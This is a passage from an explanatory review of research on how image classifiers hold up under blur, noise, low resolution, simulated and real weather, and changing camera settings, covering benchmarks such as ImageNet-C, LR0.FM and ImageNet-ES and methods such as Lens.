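Among the other large models in the same comparison, accuracy on clean pictures is a poor guide to robustness. PEcore and SigLIP 2, which both learned from pictures paired with text, classified 89.3% and 89.1% of clean pictures correctly, but scored 22.7 and 30.0 on ImageNet-C. Size alone doesn't determine robustness either, since EVA-CLIP has 18 billion weights and scored 33.0.

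Modern networks may also do well on ImageNet-C partly because the test no longer contains anything unfamiliar to them. ResNet-50 was trained almost entirely on ordinary clear photographs, so the corruptions were new to it. The millions or billions of web pictures used to train newer networks probably include many that are blurred, dark, foggy or heavily compressed. That familiarity is still useful for driving in fog, but it makes good scores weaker evidence of how a network will perform in conditions that are rare on the web.

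Progress has been slower in tasks that require locating objects. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and 61 object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. It scored each model by its worst result across all corruptions at a given severity. These scores had risen more slowly over the years than results on clean pictures, which had improved steadily. InternImage, one of the most robust segmentation models, still lost much of its accuracy on corrupted pictures. Segmentation models built on transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, were more robust than convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer.

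### Accuracy at low resolution

ImageNet-C includes pixelation but doesn't show how accuracy depends on the number of pixels. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 10 families of models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP. The study tested 66 versions of these models on 15 image collections, including pets, aircraft, textures and satellite pictures. The models had no extra training for these collections. Each model compared a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a beagle" and chose the best match.

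The researchers shrank each picture to a width of 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels and enlarged it to the model's input size. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 collections for three models of about 150 million weights each.

| Width in pixels | EVA-CLIP | MetaCLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (original) | 69.6% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| 128 | 68.8% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| 64 | 65.2% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
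| 32 | 53.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| 16 | 28.1% | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The first two halvings or near-halvings reduced EVA-CLIP's accuracy by 4 percentage points in total. The next reduced it by 12 points and the last by 25. Many of the wrong answers were close to correct, such as "bald eagle" for a vulture, so a classifier would probably lose less accuracy with coarse labels than with fine ones.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian 100 metres from the camera was 17 pixels tall, which is close to the bottom row. The comparison is rough because the researchers shrank whole photographs, and the object may fill only part of the frame. They also added no sensor noise or haze after shrinking. Real images of distant objects contain both, so real accuracy at the same number of pixels may be lower.

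Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy at low resolution, but the type of network mattered too. At a width of 32 pixels, a CLIP transformer with 150 million weights kept an average of 53% of its full-resolution accuracy, while a convolutional CLIP network with 623 million kept 44%. The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than its quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a carefully filtered collection, generally did better than models trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more image-caption pairs. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, was less robust than several models trained on far less data.

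Versions of a model that had received further training on a specific task were less robust at low resolution, and so were versions that accept larger pictures, although both changes are common ways of improving a model. Pathak and colleagues suggest that larger input sizes hurt because enlarging a 16-pixel picture to 336 pixels instead of 224 requires inventing more pixel values. All of these comparisons are between existing models, which differ in several respects at once, so they don't isolate causes.

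Sharpening the images with super-resolution networks before classification did not help. In this part of the study, EVA-CLIP was 25.0% accurate on images 16 pixels wide with ordinary enlargement, but between 8.8% and 20.9% accurate with five super-resolution networks. The data processing inequality does not rule out that such networks could help a non-ideal classifier, but these ones evidently added misleading detail.

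**The robustness score** needed repair along the way. The usual score is the fraction of accuracy that survives:

γ = accuracy at low resolution / accuracy at full resolution

This rewards models that were never any good. On 100 types of aircraft, where guessing gives 1%, a model called ALBEF was right 2.7% of the time at full resolution and 1.0% at 16 pixels. Its γ of 37% was among the highest, although it had only fallen from near-guessing to guessing. Pathak and colleagues therefore multiply γ by

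1 − exp(−200 · g²)

where g is the full-resolution accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. For ALBEF g is 0.017, the factor is 0.056 and the corrected score is 2%. For a model that beats guessing by 50 percentage points, the factor is practically 1.

Averaging over collections caused another problem. The ranking of the 66 models by average γ had a correlation of 0.99 with their ranking on ImageNet, but only 0.26 with their ranking on the satellite pictures. Most collections produced similar rankings, so they dominated the average. The researchers chose new weights that raised the second correlation to 0.49 but gave several collections almost no influence. They recommend using the weighted score to compare models, not to estimate how much accuracy a model retains. Engineers working with satellite pictures would do better to look at the results for that collection alone.

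### What a severity number means

"Severity 3" is only a position in a list of settings, not a measurement. Becker and colleagues showed how little this number means with a test called COCO-Degradation, which applies 59 operations at five levels to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection. Nineteen operations follow ImageNet-C, 24 come from research on how people judge picture quality, and 16 imitate camera faults such as a damaged focus motor or a faulty data cable.

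Their taxonomy sorts each operation by its cause, using the four stages of the imaging chain described earlier, and separately by its visible effect, such as noise, blur or lost resolution. Combining the two gives twelve groups. To compare strengths, they measured how far each operation changes the pixels. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log10(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower PSNR means a stronger change. At 20 decibels the typical change is 10% of the range from black to white, and at 40 decibels it is 1%.

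| Operation | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, picture-quality style | no change | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet-C style | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C style | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Brightness, ImageNet-C style | 21.7 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| Elastic distortion, ImageNet-C style | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

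Level 3 of one blur is about as strong as level 1 of the other. In the ImageNet-C family, level 3 brightness changes pixel values by about 23% of the range, while level 3 JPEG compression changes them by about 5%. Elastic distortion gets weaker between levels 1 and 3. Five of the 24 picture-quality operations made no measurable change at any level, and the JPEG operation in the picture-quality family had a PSNR below 5 decibels at every level. A PSNR that low for ordinary compression suggests a software fault, which would not have been visible from a table of severity numbers alone.

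When Becker and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv10-m on the pictures, the ImageNet-C operations generally lowered its score more than picture-quality operations with the same level number. Camera faults sometimes caused abrupt failures unlike those from the other two families. They repeated the test with three other detectors as a check. Part of the loss under elastic distortion is an artefact, because the operation moves the objects but not the correct boxes.

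Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how much an image's pixels have changed, which doesn't determine how hard the image is to classify. Brightening changes every pixel but leaves most outlines in place, whereas a little blur can erase the whiskers that distinguish two animals. A robustness curve is easier to interpret when it shows the measured change beside the severity level, but only the classifier's errors show which changes affect its accuracy.

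Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, based the severity of simulated corruptions on the scene and on real photographs. They tested 26 models that estimate the number of people in a picture, using 23 corruptions at three severities on 2,432 photographs. They set the length of motion blur relative to the typical spacing between heads, so that a given severity would affect images of sparse and dense crowds to a similar degree. For rain and snow, they kept contrast, brightness and colour within the ranges measured in photographs of real weather. When a corruption such as cropping removed people from view, they adjusted the correct count to match.

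The main score is the percentage increase in the average counting error. Blurring the distant part of the scene raised the error by 99%, overexposed highlights by 86%, haze that thickens with distance by 84%, Gaussian noise by 82% and lens flare by 66%. A cast shadow raised it by only 12%. The nine most harmful corruptions all arise while the camera forms or transmits the picture, and adding objects that resemble people did less harm. These percentages depend on the chosen settings, so they don't prove that poor focus is worse than haze in general.

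Percentages can mislead for the same reason as in LR0.FM. A typical model miscounted by about 8 people on one collection of street scenes and by 63 on a collection of denser crowds. Miscounting by 8 more people would raise the error by 100% in the first case and 13% in the second. Hasan and Peng therefore report both kinds of error, and found that models rank differently by clean error, corrupted error and percentage increase.

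### Calibration as severity rises

A classifier stays calibrated on corrupted images only if its confidence, the average probability it assigns to its top label, falls as much as its accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from about 76% on clean images to about 39% on ImageNet-C, so its confidence would also have to fall by about 37 percentage points. Ordinary training on clean images does not ensure this.

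Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − probability_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy and calibration on corrupted versions of ImageNet and of a collection of smaller photographs. Both worsened as severity rose, whichever method they used. One method was temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one number T before the softmax step. Engineers choose T so that the probabilities are right on held-out clean pictures. The correction worked well on clean pictures but lost much of its benefit on corrupted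 ones.

A correction that fits a network's confidence to its accuracy in clear air can leave the confidence too high in fog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-class network typically has a margin of 4 in clear air, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but is right only 88% of the time. Dividing the margin by a temperature T of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.88. In fog, the typical margin falls to 3 and the accuracy to 60%. The corrected confidence is now 0.82, which is 22 percentage points too high. A T of about 7 would suit the fog but make the confidence far too low in clear air, and the classifier isn't given the current condition as an input.

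Fitting T on a mixture of conditions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier always reports 80% confidence and is right 85% of the time in clear air and 35% of the time in fog. On a collection with 10% fog, it is perfectly calibrated overall but still far too confident in fog.

In most of the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, the best method was an ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. The networks' predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar pictures, so averaging them lowers the top class's probability. A handful of networks gave most of the benefit. But averaging lowers confidence on foggy pictures only if the networks' predictions for them differ. If all the networks learned the same wrong cue, the ensemble is as overconfident as each of them.

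Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that recent designs without convolutions were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less under corruption than that of older networks. Model size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the difference. Fog and noise therefore do not cause the same calibration error in every network, but good calibration on clear pictures is still weak evidence of good calibration in bad weather.

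### What training on corrupted pictures gains

Training on noisy pictures usually makes a network better at classifying noisy pictures. It helps less with other corruptions and can even lower accuracy, as it did in fog for Ford and colleagues' network. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur was not enough for a network to handle other kinds, and training on several kinds slightly lowered performance.

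"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations", which introduced ImageNet-C, asks researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions. The test is meant to show how a network copes with conditions it has not met, and training on them would make the network look more robust than it is. The paper supplies four extra corruptions for tuning, including mud or rain on the lens, and allows other alterations to training pictures. Repainting these pictures in the styles of various artworks, which makes surface texture a less reliable clue, lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 69.3.

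For low resolution, Pathak and colleagues left a model's weights fixed and trained a small set of added numbers that adjust its internal signals. They used sharp and shrunken versions of computer-generated pictures, and trained the added numbers to make the model's output for the shrunken version match its output for the sharp one. MetaCLIP's accuracy at 16 pixels rose from 23.4% to 30.2% on the 15 collections, none of which were used in training. Its accuracy on full-size pictures fell from 69.4% to 67.9%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the camera captures distant objects.

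Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, improved robustness without training on corrupted images. They compared a network's internal signals for clean and corrupted versions of the same image at different points in training. In the layers nearest the input, the signals were most similar early on, then diverged as the network learned finer details of clean images.

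One method stops changing certain layers after an early point, and the other resets them to an earlier state and lets them change only slowly afterward. ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with the first method and 43.1% with the second. Combining the second method with a stronger training recipe gave 46.5%, but some of that gain came from the recipe.

Yang and colleagues also tested a small network, MobileNetV2, on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Stopping the early layers lowered its mCE by 3.0 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions, 1.0 point on corruptions that take the depth of the scene into account, and 0.5 points on ImageNet-C̄, a set made from different corruptions. They had not trained the network on any of these corruptions, yet the benefit was largest on ImageNet-C, the best-known test. A robustness gain on ImageNet-C alone may therefore overstate the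 gain elsewhere.

Training on simulated weather sometimes improves performance in real weather. Ruck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on simulated fog improved the segmentation of real foggy streets, and others in which training on simulated rain helped in real rain. They also cite a case in which simple weather overlays brought little benefit or made detection worse.

### Simulated weather against real weather

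In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how segmentation models performed under simulated and real corruption. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and again on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

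The score was the mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels labeled as that class in both the model's output and the correct answer, divided by the number labeled as that class in at least one of them. The results are then averaged over classes. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the points for all models lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges for 26 independent models, the number of network combinations that the study lists for Cityscapes.

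| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing models, and that researchers need not collect real pictures for this purpose. The correlation was slightly higher when they used each model's worst simulated result instead of its average. They acknowledge that individual corruptions such as fog and brightness can fail as substitutes. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* draws the same conclusion, but it comes from the same research group and relies on the same kind of comparison.

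The results support a narrow use of simulated corruption. An engineer choosing among several segmentation models, with no pictures of bad weather, will probably choose better with the simulated average than at random. But a correlation of 0.76 accounts for only 58% of the variation in the real scores (0.76 squared), and some of that may reflect general quality, because newer and larger models tend to do better on every test. Many of the 26 combinations also share parts, so they provide less information than 26 unrelated models would, and the true ranges are wider than those in the table.

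A correlation also doesn't measure how far simulated scores are from real ones. If three models score 60, 65 and 70 in simulated fog and 20, 30 and 40 in real fog, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each model scores 30 to 40 points lower in real fog. The study therefore supports using simulated scores to rank models, but not to predict their accuracy or the probability of a label change outdoors.

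The two weak results have plausible physical explanations. The simulated fog covers near and far objects alike, while real fog hides mainly the far ones. The brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, whereas night makes them darker and adds sensor noise, glare from headlights and the colours of street lamps. A simulation that follows the physics, such as the distance-based fog model from the earlier section, might predict real conditions better.

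The better match between simulated frost and real fog is harder to explain. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a semi-transparent layer of frost may change the image in a similar way to fog. But the ranges are wide and there are several pairs to choose from, so chance could account for part of the difference.

The researchers used severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Level 3 means something different for each corruption, so the fog result might change at another level. It is also unclear whether the results carry over to classification. A segmentation model must find the edge of the road and label large areas of sky and buildings, while a classifier may receive only a crop of one animal. ACDC also shows different streets from Cityscapes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weather.

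Generative models produce more convincing weather than the ImageNet-C corruptions do. Ruck and colleagues showed AI judges both generated pictures and real photographs of bad weather. The judges accepted 95% of the pictures from the best generative model. They accepted only 93.3% of the photographs of real rain, so simulated rain can be expected to score about 93% at most. In most conditions, the judges accepted pictures from the leading generative models at least as often as real photographs. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult.

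The researchers added a second check that doesn't rely on the judges' opinions. They used CLIP and a smaller version of DINOv3 to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then measured how far the lists for simulated pictures lay from those for real photographs of the same weather. This can reveal a picture that looks right but has unusual statistics. However, it doesn't measure whether a classifier makes the same errors on simulated and real pictures.

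How real a simulated image looks is separate from how well results on it predict real performance. The simulated snow in Agnihotri and colleagues' study looks quite unlike real snow, yet the models ranked in almost the same order on both. Conversely, a generated picture may look perfect even though the deer in it has a slightly different head from the original. To find out whether generated fog and darkness are better tests than the older corruptions, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with real weather, using the same models and reporting the size of the errors as well as the ranking. ImageNet-ES avoids part of the problem by using a real camera and varying the light and the camera settings.

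## Experiments that photograph the same scene repeatedly

Researchers can photograph a stationary object repeatedly, changing the light, the camera settings or the viewpoint between shots. The correct label stays the same, and the noise comes from a real lens and sensor, so researchers do not have to simulate it, as they do when they alter a finished photograph with software. The classifier's outputs for these photographs are a sample from the distribution that simulations approximate.

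Estimating how often a classifier changes its label on a single scene requires many photographs. If the label changes in 5% of pictures, 20 independent pictures have a 36% chance of containing no change, and measuring the rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 pictures. The experiments below take tens of pictures of each scene and average the results over many scenes.

### The Wellington Posterior

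Tsuei and colleagues define the Wellington Posterior of a picture as the distribution of answers that a classifier would have given to other pictures of the same scene. The name refers to the Duke of Wellington's remark that a commander has to guess what is on the other side of the hill. Similarly, a classifier in use usually gets one picture, and many scenes could have produced it. For example, a picture of a person standing in a room can look identical to a picture of a person standing in front of a large photograph of that room.

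With many pictures of the scene, no guessing is necessary, because counting the labels is enough. Tsuei and colleagues measure the spread of the answers in four ways:

- Logit spread is the overall size of the logits' covariance matrix, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- Softmax spread treats each belief as an arrow, measures the angle between it and the average belief, and takes the standard deviation of these angles.
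- Percent non-mode is the share of pictures whose label differs from the scene's most common label, which is the label-change probability.
- Scene entropy is −Σ p_k · ln(p_k), where p_k is the share of pictures with label k.

If 15 of 20 pictures get the label "deer" and five get "dog", percent non-mode is 25% and the entropy is 0.56. If the five split into three "dog" and two "fox", percent non-mode is still 25%, but the entropy rises to 0.73. The softmax spread can be zero even when the label changes with every picture. This happens if the softmax output alternates between 0.9 for deer and 0.9 for dog, because both outputs make the same angle with their average.

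The main tests used two collections of short videos. ImageNetVid-Robust consists of neighbouring frames in which people checked that the object was clearly visible. In Objectron, someone moves a phone around a still object, such as a chair or a shoe. Tsuei and colleagues added two small sets with a wider range of viewpoints, one of photographs and one of computer-rendered pictures.

| Collection | Scenes | Pictures per scene | Average percent non-mode |
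|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetVid-Robust | 889 | 21 | 9.3% |
| Objectron | 500 | 20 | 3.2% |
| MiniObjectron (photographs) | 18 | 20 | 22.7% |
| SyntheticObjectron (rendered) | 18 | 468 | 29.1% |

In most of the video scenes, nearly every frame got the same label, so a minority of unstable scenes accounts for most of the average. The network trained on Objectron videos correctly labeled 96% of Objectron's test frames, but its labels were far less stable on the two small sets. The wider range of viewpoints in those sets probably explains part of the instability, but the new photographs and renderings may also have been unlike the videos used for training. Each set has only 18 scenes, so the averages are rough.

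### Guessing the spread from one picture

Tsuei and colleagues then tried to predict each scene's spread from its middle frame alone. The simplest method, data augmentation, treats the scene as flat and makes 20 shifted, rotated, rescaled or mirrored copies of the frame. A more realistic method estimates the distance of each pixel and calculates how the scene would look from a slightly different camera position. It worked only for Objectron, which comes with some distance measurements. For the other videos, the network that estimates distance often gave nearly the same value for the whole picture.

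The remaining methods change the network instead of the picture. Dropout switches off a random 5% of the network's units on each run. An ensemble uses 20 networks, each trained without a random part of the data. The last method, linear quadratic fine-tuning, replaces the network with a linear approximation and calculates the covariance of the logits from the covariance of the weights. The justification is that any change to the pixels has the same effect as some change to the weights of the first layer. However, the weight changes produced by retraining need not be the ones that would have the same effect as moving a camera.

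The table shows each method's average error in estimating percent non-mode, in percentage points. The bottom row shows the error from always guessing that the label never changes, which equals the average percent non-mode in the previous table.

| Method | ImageNetVid-Robust | Objectron | MiniObjectron | SyntheticObjectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 13.0 | 4.2 | 16.4 | 24.5 |
| Dropout | 11.1 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 25.4 |
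| Ensemble | 11.8 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 23.8 |
| Linear approximation | 6.7 | 3.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| 3D reconstruction | – | 2.8 | – | – |
| Always guessing zero | 9.3 | 3.2 | 22.7 | 29.1 |

On ImageNetVid-Robust, three of the four methods did worse than guessing zero. The linear approximation did better there but was by far the worst method on the two small sets. The estimates were somewhat more useful for ranking scenes by stability. They correlated with the measured values at 0.49 to 0.68 for the two video collections, but at most 0.23 for the rendered pictures.

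Tsuei and colleagues call their attempts unsuccessful and suggest that the methods may be too simple or that the video frames may be a poor standard for judging them. A short video shows one place in one kind of light, so its frames do not fairly represent the pictures the scene could produce. A better standard would need thousands of detailed 3D scenes, which the researchers considered too expensive to make. The poor results on the small sets, which they designed to be fairer, suggest that the methods are at least partly to blame.

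### ImageNet-ES

Videos mostly vary the viewpoint. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the light and camera settings instead. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen 202,000 times. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, covers 200 classes.

In the test half, the camera photographed each picture with 27 manual settings, which combined three levels each of gain, shutter time and aperture, and then five times with automatic exposure. It took these 32 photographs once with two ceiling lamps on and once with them off, for a total of 64 per picture. The shutter times ranged from 1/1,000 to 1/4 of a second. The recorded brightness would differ by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest settings if nothing clipped, so some photographs are almost black and others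 almost white.

| Network | Original file | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Under the best setting, most networks were within a few points of their accuracy on the original files, so photographing a screen does not by itself reduce accuracy much. EfficientNet-B0 was more accurate at its best setting than OpenCLIP-h was with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many weights.

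Automatic exposure performed surprisingly badly, and for three of these networks it did worse than the average manual setting. Baek and colleagues point out that manufacturers design it for human viewers rather than classifiers. The room may also have contributed, because the displayed picture filled only part of the frame, and a camera that brightens dark surroundings will overexpose a bright screen in the middle.

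With the lamps on, ResNet-50 was right 79.0% of the time in its five best camera settings and 4.5% in its five worst. The displayed pictures were the same, so on average it must have labelled at least 74% of them differently in a good setting than in a bad one. Switching the lamps off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, but by up to 18.2 points when the manual setting stayed fixed.

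Many of a classifier's labels can change even when its accuracy changes little. If the classifier goes from right to wrong on 10% of pictures when the lamps go off, and from wrong to right on 6%, its accuracy falls by only 4 points although at least 16% of its labels have changed. The difference in accuracy between two conditions is therefore only a lower limit on the share of labels that changed.

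### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

If a classifier could detect that a photograph was too degraded, it could return no label. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to do something similar by scoring how closely each picture resembles the training data, so that software can reject pictures with low scores. Researchers usually test these detectors on new content, such as close-ups of textures given to a network trained only on objects.

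Baek and colleagues tested five detectors on ImageNet-ES with EfficientNet-B0. The scores covered the whole range from familiar to unfamiliar, so it would not have made sense to accept all the photographs or to reject them all. The researchers therefore used a more practical standard, under which a detector should accept the photographs that the network labels correctly and reject the others.

By this standard, the newer methods did worse than the older ones. ViM was the best of the five methods at recognising new content, but on ImageNet-ES it accepted many photographs taken in settings where the network's accuracy was close to zero. The oldest method, which uses only the largest class probability, separated right from wrong answers more clearly. None of the five did well on both tasks, so a good result on new objects is weak evidence that a detector will flag darkness, glare or noise.

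### Transfer between simulated and real noise

Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on software corruptions helps with real photographs, and whether training on real photographs helps with software corruptions. They trained a ResNet-50 further on ImageNet pictures, with and without strong digital alterations. In some versions, they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES. The table gives accuracy on the same 200 classes, with ImageNet-C as the test of simulated corruption.

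| Further training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Digital alterations | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real camera photographs | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with digitally altered images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not improve it on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on real photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by only 0.8 on ImageNet-C.

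Part of the 6.2 points may reflect features of the equipment, because the training and test photographs showed different pictures but came from the same camera, screen and room. A separate comparison also complicates the result. In it, a public version of ResNet-50 trained with the same digital alterations was 11.2 points more accurate than the ordinary version across the manual settings. According to the study, the more accurate version had also learned from a much larger set of pictures, which could explain the gain.

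### From screens to prints

A screen produces its own light, so room lighting has a limited effect on how it looks. For a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025) printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets. They photographed each sheet under six combinations of lamp brightness and direction, with the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, for a total of 192,000 photographs.

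The prints were much harder to classify than the images on the screen. Averaged over 12 networks, accuracy with automatic exposure was 59.8% for the screen and 34.2% for the prints, compared with 90.7% for the original files. A randomly chosen manual setting gave 65.6% for the screen and 21.4% for the prints. Short exposures worked well with the glowing screen but often left the prints too dark. How much camera settings affect accuracy therefore depends on the object as well as on the camera and the room.

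### Choosing camera settings for the classifier

These results suggest that a camera could reduce the variation by choosing settings that suit the classifier. The 2025 study introduces a simple method for this, called Lens. The camera photographs the scene with several settings, the classifier processes all the photographs, and the program keeps the answer with the highest confidence. If b_k(x_p) is the probability of label k for the photograph taken with setting p, Lens picks the p with the largest value of

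max_k b_k(x_p)

Lens needs no training and no correct labels. The probabilities do not have to be calibrated, because Lens only compares photographs of the same scene. The table gives average accuracy for the 12 networks. Two of the methods use the correct labels to choose the settings, which is possible only in an experiment.

| Method | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
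| Best single setting for everything (uses labels) | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture (uses labels) | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens was far more accurate than automatic exposure on both collections. On the prints, however, it was only 1.5 points better than a single well-chosen setting, and for a few networks it was slightly worse. Most of the gain there came from avoiding bad exposures rather than from adapting to each picture. The figures in the last row exaggerate what a better method could achieve, because a picture counts as correct if any of its 27 photographs is labeled correctly.

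The photographs that Lens chose sometimes looked too dark or too bright to people. When Baek and colleagues replaced the confidence score with each of four out-of-distribution scores, a small network's accuracy on the screen pictures fell from 73.8% to between 47.2% and 53.4%. They also tried three methods that adjust the network to new conditions while it runs. On screen pictures photographed with automatic exposure, the network's accuracy was at most 34.2% with these methods, compared with 39.2% without them.

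The shutter times for all 27 photographs add up to 2.41 seconds, not counting any delay for changing settings or reading the sensor. The 18 settings with the shortest shutter times take 0.16 seconds in total. With only those settings, the small network kept its accuracy on the screen (73.7%), but its accuracy on the prints, which need long exposures more, fell from 34.6% to 25.1%.

Lens fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. Suppose the classifier labels 26 photographs "deer" with a probability of 0.7 each, and one overexposed photograph "dog" with 0.95. Lens then selects "dog". Picking the highest of 27 probabilities also tends to select such errors, so the winning probability is an even less reliable estimate of the chance of being right than the probability for an ordinary photograph.

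A vote among several photographs is less sensitive to a single bad one. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, developed such a method for CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. It works in four steps:

1. The camera photographs the scene with up to 27 settings, and software makes 63 cropped or mirrored copies of each photograph.
2. For each setting, the program calculates the mean and variance of the signals in the network's first three layers and compares them with the values for ordinary ImageNet pictures. It keeps the five settings with the closest match.
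3. From the 320 versions that these settings provide, it keeps the 3% with the lowest entropy, which are those where the belief is most concentrated on one label.
4. The remaining versions, about nine, each cast one vote.

Standard CLIP with automatic exposure correctly classified 49.0% of the screen pictures and 37.7% of the prints. The best methods that adapt the model after it receives the photograph raised this to 58.2% and 41.7%. Lens with standard CLIP reached 82.5% and 61.1%. The new method reached 87.9% and 67.3%, but it used a version of CLIP with further training. Adding simulated changes of brightness and colour to the automatic photographs usually lowered accuracy. The data processing inequality implies that software cannot recover detail the sensor never recorded.

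Im and colleagues also separated the effect of voting from that of choosing settings. Choosing the single most confident setting gave 84.3% accuracy on the screen and 65.1% on the prints. Taking a vote among the five most confident settings raised this to 87.0% and 66.8%. Choosing the five by their similarity to ImageNet instead added only 0.9 and 0.5 points. Most of the improvement over Lens therefore came from using several photographs.

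The similarity test may also have had an unusual advantage, because the displayed pictures came from ImageNet. The researchers repeated the experiment with statistics from a general collection of web pictures and with standard CLIP. The method only matched Lens on the screen, at 82.5%, but still beat it by 2.7 points on the prints.

### What flat, still pictures leave out

Camera control is easier in these experiments than it would be outdoors, because nothing moves and everything photographed lies on one flat surface. The motion blur from long shutter times and the narrow focus of wide apertures therefore hardly matter. Im and colleagues recommend their method for still scenes, such as those in industrial inspection, and list moving ones as future work.

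A picture of a deer also keeps the lighting of the original photograph. Turning on a lamp brightens the whole print, but doesn't move the shadow under the deer's neck or put a highlight on its wet fur. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen leaves out much of the interaction between light and solid objects, and prints only partly solve the problem. Both collections also come from one model of camera in a dark indoor enclosure, with no fog, rain or snow.

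With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 classified only 17.6% of the prints correctly. This can't be typical of automatic cameras, because the model classifies 86% of the original ImageNet files correctly, and many of those web photographs were presumably taken with automatic exposure too. The low accuracy probably reflects the combination of the enclosure, the lamps and the printed sheets.

The researchers chose the grid of 27 settings, and each setting counts equally in the averages. A camera in normal use would choose a nearly black exposure less often than a good one. The collections therefore show how a classifier's predictions change from one known condition to another, but not how likely a label is to change on a real road.

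### Thirty readings of each picture

The few-photon experiment by Ma and colleagues holds everything fixed except the random arrival of photons. Its 30 readings of a shirt, described in the first section, were part of a larger test with 200 pictures from FashionMNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each light pattern, the detector recorded only whether any photon arrived. If a pattern sends λ photons to an ideal detector on average, the chance of a detection is

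1 − exp(−λ)

which is 39% when λ is 0.5. The researchers call the method photon-aware because they trained the patterns and the network together, with this randomness included in the training.

The spread of the 30 outputs depended on the class. The outputs for the trousers hardly varied, but for the shirt, the classifier also gave noticeable values to "coat" and "pullover". It likewise confused pullovers with coats, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots with one another. Photon noise therefore mostly switched labels between classes with similar outlines.

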